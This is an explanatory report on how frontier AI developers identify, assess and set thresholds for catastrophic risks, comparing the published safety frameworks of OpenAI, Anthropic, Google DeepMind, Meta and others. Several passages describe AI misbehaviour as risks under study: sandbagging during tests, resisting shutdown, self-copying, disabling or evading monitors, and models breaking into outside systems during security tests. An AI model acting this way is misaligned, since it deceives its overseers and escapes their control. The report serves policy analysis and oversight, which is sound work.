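# Risk management at frontier AI developers: how companies identify, assess, treat and monitor risks, and how they compare

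## The risk management cycle and the documents that describe it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available. Their models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. The same abilities could help someone break into a power company's network or make a pathogen more dangerous. A model might also take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Risk management is the process of finding such dangers, deciding how much risk to accept, and keeping the risk below that level. Many of the leading developers describe their process in a published policy, generally called a safety framework. OpenAI calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework.

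### The basic terms

The vocabulary of risk management is older than AI, and aviation illustrates it well. Ice on a wing is a hazard, meaning a possible source of harm. The risk combines how likely the ice is to bring the plane down with how many people would die. The risk tolerance is the limit on how much risk is acceptable, which the Federal Aviation Administration sets in the United States. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single plane.

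A heater in the front edge of the wing is a safeguard. Heaters sometimes break, and pilots sometimes switch them on late, so some chance of a crash remains with the heater installed. This is the residual risk, and the engineer has to show that it is below the tolerance.

Engineers can't measure risk directly, so they use measurable signs of it. A key risk indicator shows how much danger is present, and a key control indicator shows how well a safeguard works. On an aircraft, an ice detector provides a key risk indicator, and a test of how quickly the heater clears the wing provides a key control indicator. For an AI model, the risk indicator might be a score on a test of hacking skill, and the control indicator might be the share of malicious requests that the safeguards block.

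### The cycle, step by step

Campos and colleagues, most of them at the risk management organisation SaferAI, adapted these ideas to AI development. They reviewed the steps that established industries share and grouped them into four components: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. They included monitoring in treatment because both are meant to keep risk below the tolerance. Older schemes make monitoring a separate step, which makes the order of work easier to follow.

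| Step | What it takes in | What it hands on |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Published lists of AI risks; surprises from testing the model | Risk models, which trace step by step how a hazard could lead to harm |
| Analysis and evaluation | Risk models and a risk tolerance | Paired thresholds: at this level of danger, safeguards must work at least this well |
| Treatment | The required level of safeguard | Working safeguards and an estimate of residual risk |
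| Monitoring | Repeated measurements of the model, the safeguards and the outside world | Warnings that a threshold has been crossed, a safeguard is failing or a new hazard has appeared |
| Governance | Reports from every other step | Decisions, named owners and independent checks |

Cyberattacks are a risk already described in the literature, and Campos and colleagues would let a company leave out a known risk only where scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model. To find unknown risks, they want open-ended red teaming, in which testers inside and outside the company probe a model without a fixed list of things to look for. Analysts then write a risk model, which lays out the steps that lead to harm. In a cyberattack, a criminal group might pick a target, find a flaw in its software, write code to exploit the flaw, get in and plant malware. For each step, analysts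 can estimate how much an AI model would help and the probability of success. Nuclear engineers work in a similar way with event trees, which run forward from a first failure, and fault trees, which run backward from an accident to its causes.

Analysis turns the risk model into numbers that staff can act on. The risk a company tolerates, the model's capability and the strength of its safeguards are linked, so fixing any two determines the third. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model with a certain hacking score and no safeguards would bring a 4% chance per year of a major attack, and that the company tolerates 1%. The safeguards then have to cut the chance by three quarters. If the best available safeguards can only halve it, the company has to limit itself to a model whose risk without safeguards is 2% or less. Campos and colleagues think AI companies are usually in this position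 because few safeguards exist against the gravest risks, which leaves capability as the main thing a company can vary. If the required safeguards are out of reach, their rule is to stop development until they exist.

The 4% is hard to arrive at. Campos and colleagues suggest asking security experts which tasks a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large listed company rose by ten percentage points. Those tasks then become the test, which ties its scores to a real-world risk. They concede that such links between test scores and real harm are still hard to establish, and they label their worked example fictional.

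Risk treatment covers three kinds of measures. Containment measures keep the model from being stolen or getting out of the company's control. Deployment measures, such as input and output filters, limit what users can do with it. Assurance processes provide positive evidence that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it. According to Campos and colleagues, nobody had demonstrated an assurance process that gave strong guarantees for a large language model as of early 2025.

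Monitoring means repeating the measurements during training and after release, for both the model and its safeguards. It also means tracking outside changes, such as criminals making more use of language models, that can raise the risk even if the model stays the same. Governance determines who makes decisions and who checks them. In the framework proposed by Campos and colleagues, a named senior manager owns each risk, a chief risk officer advises and challenges but owns none, the board oversees management, and auditors test the whole arrangement. A risk register lists each risk's owner, its level before and after safeguards, its indicators and the plan for managing it.

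Most of this work can come before the main training run. Campos and colleagues argue for doing it early because strong security takes a long time to build and commercial pressure to cut corners grows as a release date approaches. Developers can use scaling laws, which relate computing power to ability, to forecast roughly which thresholds a model will cross, and then confirm the forecast by testing.

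All of this is a proposal for how companies should work. When Campos and colleagues wrote it, they knew of no AI developer that had explicitly set a risk tolerance in their sense. SaferAI is also not a disinterested observer, since it co-wrote the framework of G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, according to Campos (2025) in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*. He also said that the European Union's code for general-purpose AI had since "largely improved upon" SaferAI's scheme. The scheme is still a useful yardstick because it specifies what each step must provide to the next.

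### What is different about general-purpose AI

Unlike a wing heater, which has one job, a general-purpose model has no fixed list of uses, and a new feature can create a way to cause harm that the risk model left out. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long inputs. Even if a developer keeps dangerous biology out of the training data, a user could paste the relevant papers into the conversation.

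A model's abilities also change between tests. After training ends, users and developers find better prompts, connect the model to tools or wrap it in software that lets it work through long tasks, and any of these can make it more capable. Test results therefore go out of date even if the model itself stays the same. Campos and colleagues want tests repeated at fixed time intervals as well as after set increases in training compute.

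Aviation became safe largely by learning from accidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a SaferAI study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that AI developers can rely on the same method, because some of the possible harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could be global or irreversible. They add that a model might hide what it can do during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, or work around its developer's restrictions. Tests would then be unreliable where the danger is greatest. A model could also cause damage before release, either during training or while only the company's own staff use it.

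These features make it more important to act before anything has gone wrong, but they also remove the accident record that would make a probability trustworthy. A sceptic can fairly object that a figure from an expert survey resembles aviation's figure but lacks the same evidence. Campos and colleagues reasonably answer that a company that states no risk tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders cannot see or challenge it.

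### The Seoul commitments and who has published a framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety frameworks before the AI summit in Seoul. The wider practice dates from 21 May 2024, when the British government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the French developer Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now known as Z.ai. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, lists the main commitments as publishing a safety framework, setting explicit thresholds for "intolerable" risk, and not developing or deploying models that exceed them. The signatories had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

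Four more companies have signed since, bringing the total to twenty, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR counts twelve companies with a published policy, as do Stelling and colleagues. The twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, G42, Naver and Magic.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which rated nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026, found no published framework from Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and its reviewers told Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai and Mistral had both signed the Seoul commitments, but DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original sixteen signatories.

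On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek posted a policy on its website that names four areas of concern: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes three tiers for unreleased models. L1 models are weaker in the relevant area than the strongest open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). L2 models match or beat the strongest open-weight model but fall short of the frontier, and L3 models are at or beyond the frontier. A new ethics committee must approve any release of an L2 or L3 model's weights. For L3 models, an assessment must also show that the residual risk is sufficiently below the company's red lines.

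The document is a summary of the policy, according to a Chinese-language article by 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. The article also reports that before DeepSeek opens a model, it tests the model without the filters that run on its servers. This is sound, because downloaded weights do not include those filters. The tiers are weaker, because they compare a model with other companies' models instead of measuring harm directly. A model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer, merely because a rival had released the weights of a stronger one. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed several companies measuring risk against their competitors, and warned that this could lower standards at all of them.

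The other three companies show less change. In August 2026 Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks to test and strengthen safeguards, after finding that the model was highly capable at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). That was a real precaution, but it covered only one model and doesn't show what Z.ai will do with the next. Mistral announced its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of that month. As of early December, it appears to have published no full framework. The July finding is still the latest evidence on Alibaba Cloud.

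### Four kinds of document and what they can prove

A safety framework describes what a company plans to do. It can prove that the company made a particular commitment by a particular date, which outsiders can then hold it to, but it cannot show that staff follow it. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, which relies on these documents. If a company writes only that it "may consider" a pause, outsiders can hardly show that it broke its commitment. Companies also revise their frameworks, often without a log of the changes, so any claim about what a company has promised needs a date.

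A legal compliance framework covers similar ground but is written for a regulator. Laws in the European Union and California now refer to such documents, and following the EU's Code of Practice is one way for a company to show that it complies. Because the Code prescribes what a framework must contain, it can require information that a voluntary policy might omit. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's technology department, explains that a framework under the Code must describe who holds four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories send their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a company that has not published a framework may still have filed one, but the public cannot judge its quality. Companies also publish accounts of how their existing practices fit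 the Code. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in July 2026. Such an account shows how the company interprets its duties, but not whether it meets them.

A system card accompanies a particular model and reports the tests the company ran and the safeguards it applied. Because it describes what the company has already done, it is better evidence of practice than any framework. But the company chose the tests, ran most of them and wrote up the results. Readers cannot see which tests the company left out, and a low score might mean that the model is weak or that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out its abilities. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that for every model, companies decide such things as what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when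 to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions.

A risk report argues from the test results to a judgement about how much risk there is. For example, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, assesses the risks of current models under a named framework. The Code's counterpart is the model report, which METR's template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), lists separately from the framework. The strictest form of such an argument is a safety case, which ties every claim to evidence that the risk is acceptable in a stated setting. According to Stelling and colleagues, the usual arguments are that the model is unable to do the harm, that the safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. An outsider can check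 whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but checking whether the premises are true requires access to the model, or a tester who has had access and is free to publish.

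## Identifying hazards: which risks companies look for and which they miss

Companies build tests and safeguards for the hazards on their lists, so a hazard missing from the list will probably get neither, however carefully they carry out the later steps. Drawing up the list involves deciding which known risks to cover, working out how each could lead to harm, and searching for risks that nobody has described yet.

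Published frameworks do poorly on risk identification. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them and found a median of 16%, with scores ranging from 7% (Cohere, Naver and Microsoft) to 32% (OpenAI). A company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored 47%, so companies could improve substantially without new science. The scoring ended before February 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have published new documents since.

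### Which known risks companies cover

Nine of the twelve companies monitored two to four kinds of risk. The table compares five documents: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements. Meta lists the disasters it wants to prevent, while the other companies mostly list levels of AI ability.

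| Risk | OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI, May 2026 | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google, April 2026 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Three tiers | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Three outcomes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under research | Named, but no tiers of their own | No threshold | Same thresholds as biological and chemical | Under research |
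| Cyberattack | Tracked | Three tiers | No threshold | One threshold | Three outcomes |
| Automated AI research | Tracked | Part of loss of control | One threshold | Two thresholds | Part of loss of control |
| Loss of control | Under research | Three tiers, mostly exploratory | One threshold | One threshold | Two outcomes |
| Manipulation | Removed | Named, but no tiers | No threshold | One exploratory threshold | Not covered, though large-scale scams count as cyberattack |

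All four companies cover biological and chemical weapons. They also cover automated AI research, although it harms nobody directly. Anthropic includes it because faster AI research could bring on all the other threats very quickly. OpenAI worries that new risks would emerge faster than its staff could find and contain them.

The most surprising gap is that Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it ranks highest. It covers wider legal duties in separate documents. The policy now requires regular Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain how it chose the risks it assessed, so outsiders will at least be able to challenge its reasoning.

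Google, Meta and OpenAI treat nuclear weapons differently. Google puts them under the same thresholds as biological and chemical weapons. Meta leaves them for further research because the main obstacle to building a bomb is getting the material, which a model cannot supply. OpenAI makes the same point and adds that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting. The difficulty of getting material is a good reason to think the risk is lower, but secrecy only makes the risk harder to measure.

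Cohere left out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk that a model acts or copies itself without human direction. It argued that studies of whether such abilities will arise and cause harm are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", and often lack a clear account of how the harm would come about. This may be a fair description of a young field, but it is a weak reason to leave out a risk, because poor studies leave the size of the risk unknown. That is far from the scientific agreement that Campos and colleagues ask for. The argument is also weaker now that Fortune (2026) has reported incidents in which models from several developers got into outside systems during security tests.

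Most companies give little or no explanation for the risks they leave out. In the SaferAI study, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for documenting why they excluded a risk.

### OpenAI's five criteria and the case of persuasion

OpenAI publishes a test for what belongs on its list. Under the April 2025 framework, it tracks an ability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: staff can trace a path from the ability to a severe harm.
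- Measurable: staff can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools available around 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

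Meta uses almost the same list of criteria, and OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework as an influence. Meta has no separate criterion for measurement, but it requires a scenario that its staff can simulate, which is nearly equivalent.

A company that only tracks measurable risks can leave out a grave danger because nobody has a good test for it yet. OpenAI addresses this with a second list, called Research Categories, which includes a model working for long periods without human direction, hiding its abilities during tests, copying itself and resisting shutdown, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI promises to develop tests for these risks and sets out possible responses in the meantime. For example, if a model becomes dangerous enough in any tracked area, the company may require a report on its safeguards against misalignment. This is sensible, although OpenAI makes much weaker commitments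 for risks on the second list than for those on the first.

Persuasion was on OpenAI's main list until April 2025, when the company removed it altogether. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, its investigations of influence operations, and its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-made content. It didn't specify which criterion persuasion failed, but severity is the most likely, because OpenAI referred to its definition of severe harm in the same passage. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas. The objection is reasonable here, because none of the replacement measures includes a test result that would stop a release.

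Thirteen months later, OpenAI added manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a risk that companies must assess. OpenAI's definition includes influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework also sets a much lower severity threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident.

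The change is limited. OpenAI describes three tiers of danger for each of the other risks in the document but none for manipulation. It is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore included manipulation in a compliance document because of the law, but did not put it back on its own list of risks.

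Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), and tests for it with human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) described a study in which researchers recorded people's attitudes on a subject, then randomly assigned each person to a comparison group without AI, a group that faced explicit steering, or a group that faced non-explicit steering. The researchers then measured attitudes again and looked for changes in behaviour.

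Such experiments show that a company can measure at least part of the danger before release. They don't fully answer OpenAI's argument, because an influence campaign also depends on fake accounts, wide reach and repetition, which a laboratory study can't easily reproduce. Google still calls its threshold exploratory, and argues that this kind of harm spreads more slowly and that society has ways to defend itself.

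### How a risk model connects a disaster to an ability

After listing a risk, analysts have to work out how a model could cause it. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta the highest score for this work, at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%.

Meta identifies risks by starting with a disaster and working backwards to the scenarios that could cause it. One of the outcomes in its April 2026 framework is a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and that AI has made much easier or cheaper to carry out. In the scenario Meta describes for this outcome, attackers target an organisation with the level of security usual for its type. They break into the network, gain greater access, move between machines, and find and copy sensitive data. They might demand a ransom or steal the company's most valuable intellectual property.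 The model helps them do all this at much less cost or in much less time than they could without frontier AI.

The last step is to ask what the model would have to be able to do. Meta lists four examples:

- plan and carry out a whole intrusion into a well-defended corporate network without setting off alarms
- write convincing, personalised phishing messages on a massive scale
- create malware that reliably evades common detection tools
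- map a complex network and find ways through it much faster than a professional could

Staff can test for each of these, for instance by asking the model to break into a practice network of several machines with standard defences. A high score on a hacking test would be hard to interpret without the scenario, which lets staff say which part of a real attack the model has made easier.

Meta improved this scenario in 2026 by extending it to targets with weaker security. In the earlier version, which Stelling and colleagues reproduced, the target was a fully patched network with state-of-the-art security. Many real targets are much easier to attack, and a model too weak to break into a major bank might still cripple a hospital that runs old software.

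Meta publishes only an outline of the scenario and withholds the detailed steps because it is unsure how to balance openness against security. That concern is reasonable, particularly for biological weapons, but xAI has published five concrete steps for biological and chemical weapons. Stelling and colleagues consider these the best example in any framework. Meta also gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell which scenarios it thinks most likely.

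No company in the SaferAI study published the probability and severity of its scenarios. Cohere rated the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplied likelihood, severity and "observability" to get a risk score, but neither company tied its ratings to a step-by-step account of how the harm would happen. OpenAI says in its 2026 compliance document that it now estimates severity and probability for cyberattack, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but it doesn't publish the estimates.

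Working backwards from a disaster is harder for loss of control, because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. Meta therefore looks for failures that many such disasters would share, and it names two. The first is that staff can no longer judge before deployment whether a model is safe, which could happen if new abilities appeared faster than staff could test them or if the model behaved differently in tests than in real use. The second is that staff can no longer monitor a model in use, which could happen if it disabled its monitors or learned to avoid them.

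This gives Meta something it can test now, but the risk model ends before any harm occurs. Meta assumes that a catastrophe would eventually follow if people permanently lost control of a powerful system. The assumption is cautious, but it provides no estimate of harm to compare with a risk tolerance.

### Searching for risks that are not on the list

In most red teaming, testers have a target, such as getting a model to give instructions for making a nerve agent. Even a good test of this kind will not reveal dangers unrelated to chemistry. Open-ended red teaming, which has no fixed target, is meant to find those dangers.

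Stelling and colleagues gave every company between 0% and 10% for its process for finding new kinds of risk. On their scale, 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject and 10% means it barely does. Amazon and G42 indicated that red teaming might bring up new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the three described how it would look for them. Some companies may do more in practice than their frameworks describe. Anthropic, for example, described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 research paper, but its framework didn't mention the practice, so Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether it had continued.

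A serious search would need suitable people, enough time, clear triggers and a way to feed findings back into the risk model. Suppose a company connects its model to a telephone line, and after a week of testing, a tester finds that the model can talk a bank's call-centre staff into resetting a stranger's password. A biologist or a professional hacker might never have thought to try this, but a fraud investigator probably would. The team therefore needs people from outside the fields the company already covers. It also needs to start well before release, because managers will be reluctant to delay a launch over a problem found the night before.

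The telephone connection should trigger the search because it lets the model do something it could not do before. An accident or a strange test result should also trigger it. Someone then has to take responsibility for the finding, decide whether it belongs in the existing risk model for cyberattacks or needs a new one, and order a test by a fixed date. Otherwise, the finding may be reported in a system card without being acted on. This follow-up appears to be missing across the industry, since no company scored above 10% for using red-team findings to update its risk models.

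Meta comes closest to describing such a process. It holds workshops periodically and when a model has new abilities, with outside experts where relevant, to identify new disasters and new ways for them to happen. It also draws on user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. If a workshop turns up a new danger, Meta designs a test for it. The framework doesn't specify how often Meta holds the workshops or how many people attend. Workshops also depend on what experts can imagine, and testers who spend time with the model may find dangers that nobody imagined.

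One of the newer dangers on Meta's list is "physical autonomy", such as a model directing a swarm of drones to injure people. Meta has written a sample scenario and suggested a first test, in which the model must fly a simulated drone in from down the street and land it on a particular piece of furniture. If the model failed, Meta could rule out the danger for now. Meta has not yet added physical autonomy to the outcomes that can delay a release, because it considers the available tests too immature.

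Google and OpenAI say less about how they look for new risks. Google writes that it continues to assess whether severe risks could arise in other areas but doesn't explain how. OpenAI periodically reviews its Research Categories and sends the results to its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee that can recommend changes to the framework. This review can raise the status of risks that someone already suspects, but it will not find new ones.

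### Harms to individual users and the case for a narrow scope

The lists omit some well-known harms. Several families have sued AI companies for wrongful death. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has denied responsibility. Whatever the courts decide, a death like this falls far below the severity that either of OpenAI's documents requires.

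Adding up many such deaths would not necessarily change that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 500 million users and causes one death a year per million users. The total would be 500 deaths a year, ten times the 50 in OpenAI's compliance document. But the document counts deaths from a single incident, and these would happen one at a time, in separate conversations.

Companies have good reasons to keep their frameworks narrow. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. A company can learn from complaints, lawsuits and press reports that its chatbot gives dangerous advice, and then fix it, but after an engineered pandemic it may be too late to correct the mistake. The strongest commitments would also be hard to apply more widely. OpenAI promises to halt development if a model reaches the highest level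 of danger before the company has specified adequate safeguards. No company would make that promise for every harm a chatbot might cause, and one that tried would probably weaken the promise.

Companies may still address harms that their frameworks leave out. Anthropic covers other harms through its usage policy and its research on the effects of AI on society. OpenAI studies how its models affect users' emotional well-being. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* covers content safety and the model's general behaviour as well as catastrophic risks, but states that the first two fall outside the framework.

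However, these other measures may commit a company to much less, as OpenAI's replacements for its persuasion category did. A narrow scope can also exclude very large harms that happen slowly. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophes may not meet its criteria because they unfold gradually or because people could partly repair the damage. One danger Meta is still researching is that people come to rely on AI so heavily that they lose the skill to supervise it, which could take years and never produce an identifiable incident.

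On balance, companies are justified in limiting their promises to halt development to a narrow set of risks, but this doesn't justify making no measurable promises about other risks. For each serious harm it leaves out, a company could publish its reason for doing so, name the team responsible for that harm and state what evidence would make it delay a release. It could do this for self-harm or manipulation without treating either as equivalent to a biological weapon.

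## Setting risk tolerance and capability thresholds

To judge when a model has become too dangerous to release, staff need an if-then rule based on the company's risk tolerance, not just a list of hazards. If a key risk indicator, such as the model's score on a hacking test, reaches a certain level, then a key control indicator, such as the share of attacks stopped, must reach a matching level. Stelling and colleagues want companies to justify each pair of levels with a risk model, so that outsiders can see why meeting the control level would keep residual risk below the tolerance.

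### From a tolerance to a rule

The figures in this example are invented. Criminals make 100 attempts a year to shut down a hospital network, and 0.1% succeed, which is one success every ten years on average. A new model, released without safeguards, would raise the success rate to 0.5%. The expected number of successful attacks would rise by 0.4 a year, from 0.1 to 0.5.

The company has decided to tolerate 0.01 added attacks a year, or one a century. Its safeguards can therefore let through only a fortieth of the added risk and must stop the other 97.5%. In general, the share that safeguards must stop is:

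1 − tolerance ÷ (attempts per year × rise in success rate)

The 0.5% success rate is an estimate and could easily be wrong. The table shows what happens if the true rate is higher and everything else stays the same.

| Success rate with the model | Added attacks a year, no safeguards | Share safeguards must stop | Added attacks a year if safeguards stop 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 97.5% | 0.01 |
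| 1% | 0.9 | 98.9% | 0.02 |
| 5% | 4.9 | 99.8% | 0.12 |

Moving from 97.5% to 99.8% cuts the share of added risk that may get through from one part in 40 to one part in 490. A company that built its safeguards for the first row, but whose actual situation matched the last, would be taking twelve times the risk it had agreed to.

Errors in the other inputs matter less in this example. If there were 200 attempts a year instead of 100, the residual risk would only double. Analysts can also roughly estimate the number of attempts from past attacks, but they have no record of attacks made with an unreleased model from which to estimate the success rate. The threshold is therefore about as reliable as the estimate of the success rate. The model might also attract new criminals by making attacks easier. With 300 attempts a year and a 0.5% success rate, it would add 1.4 successful attacks a year,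 and safeguards would have to stop 99.3% of the added risk.

Engineers usually deal with this kind of uncertainty by adding a safety margin, and Stelling and colleagues ask AI companies to do the same because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Here, a company that couldn't rule out 5% would plan as if the figure were 5%. Anthropic once kept a "6× buffer" between its current models and a capability threshold, but dropped it in October 2024. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Doubt about whether six was the right figure is a poor reason to have no figure, since a company that knows less about a model needs a wider margin.

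Companies need to choose the control indicator just as carefully. A filter that blocks 97.5% of harmful requests in a test does not necessarily remove 97.5% of the added risk, because attackers can try again. If each try had an independent 2.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 tries would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The company would need to measure how often persistent attackers get what they need, which is harder to test.

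### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets two capability levels, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI will not release it until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risk. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework. It appears not to have published a new version by early December, and it used the existing Critical definition when it rated its Astra model on 1 September.

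Version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The table's entries for Amazon and Microsoft come from their February 2025 frameworks, the xAI entry from its August 2025 framework, and the Google entry from its September 2025 framework. Google revised its framework in April 2026 and now has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons.

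| Company | Threshold | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Capability |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | Removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | Finds and builds "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | Capability |
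| Anthropic, known weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Capability |
| Anthropic, automated research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Capability, or observed effect |
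| Google DeepMind, biological and chemical | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Estimated risk |
| Meta, cyber | A cyberattack causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, made much easier or cheaper by AI | Outcome, traced back to capability |
| xAI, biological and chemical | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Test score, for the safeguard |
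| Amazon, weapons | Lets a non-expert reliably produce and use a weapon of mass destruction, beyond what public tools allow | Capability |
| Microsoft | Rates models low, medium, high or critical on weapons, cyberattack and autonomy | Capability |

(A zero-day exploit is an attack on a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

Several entries compare the model with what people could do without it. OpenAI compares novices who have the model with novices who have the tools of 2021. For its second weapons threshold, which covers new weapons, Anthropic uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Because both dates are fixed, a model's measured uplift doesn't shrink when a rival releases something similar.

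Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026, and it is now unusually specific, with enough detail for a tester to design an experiment. A model reaches the threshold if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists and take a weapon from design to use. Footnotes define "well-funded" as having something like millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and "a small number" as hundreds of people. They also specify that the harm would have to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

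OpenAI's biological threshold is harder to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the April 2025 version, points out that the threshold doesn't specify whether the model has to help 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the invented example above, this would be like not specifying whether the success rate was 0.1% or 5%. The essay also criticizes the High threshold for cyberattacks for depending on "automating" the work, because a model could make human hackers far more productive before it automated anything.

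The two companies' thresholds for automated AI research also differ more than they appear to. Anthropic's second condition is a doubling of the pace of progress, meaning two years' worth of progress in one year. If computing power and better algorithms together normally brought a ninefold gain each year, a doubled pace would bring an 81-fold gain, because the gains multiply. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement has a comparable condition, but it requires a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Progress at three times the normal pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but fall short of OpenAI's highest one. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, which a model reaches when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

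Anthropic added its research threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and adjusted the definition again in April and July. Under the July change, the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research while other sources of progress slow down and the overall pace stays level, because the trend might continue. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

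The reasoning is coherent, but the threshold could stay uncrossed while AI did most of the research. It also depends on a comparison with how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe directly. The first condition, replacing the whole research staff, doesn't require that comparison, although it would be very hard to meet. According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), the Financial Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had activated part of the policy.

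Outsiders will suspect a company that redefines a threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with a log of the changes and its reasons for them, so outsiders can at least test that suspicion.

### What a threshold should measure

Most companies define thresholds by capability because testers can examine a model's abilities before anyone outside the company uses it. A model's capabilities also change less than the world around it. A company can find out whether its model can break into a well-defended network without knowing how many criminal groups exist.

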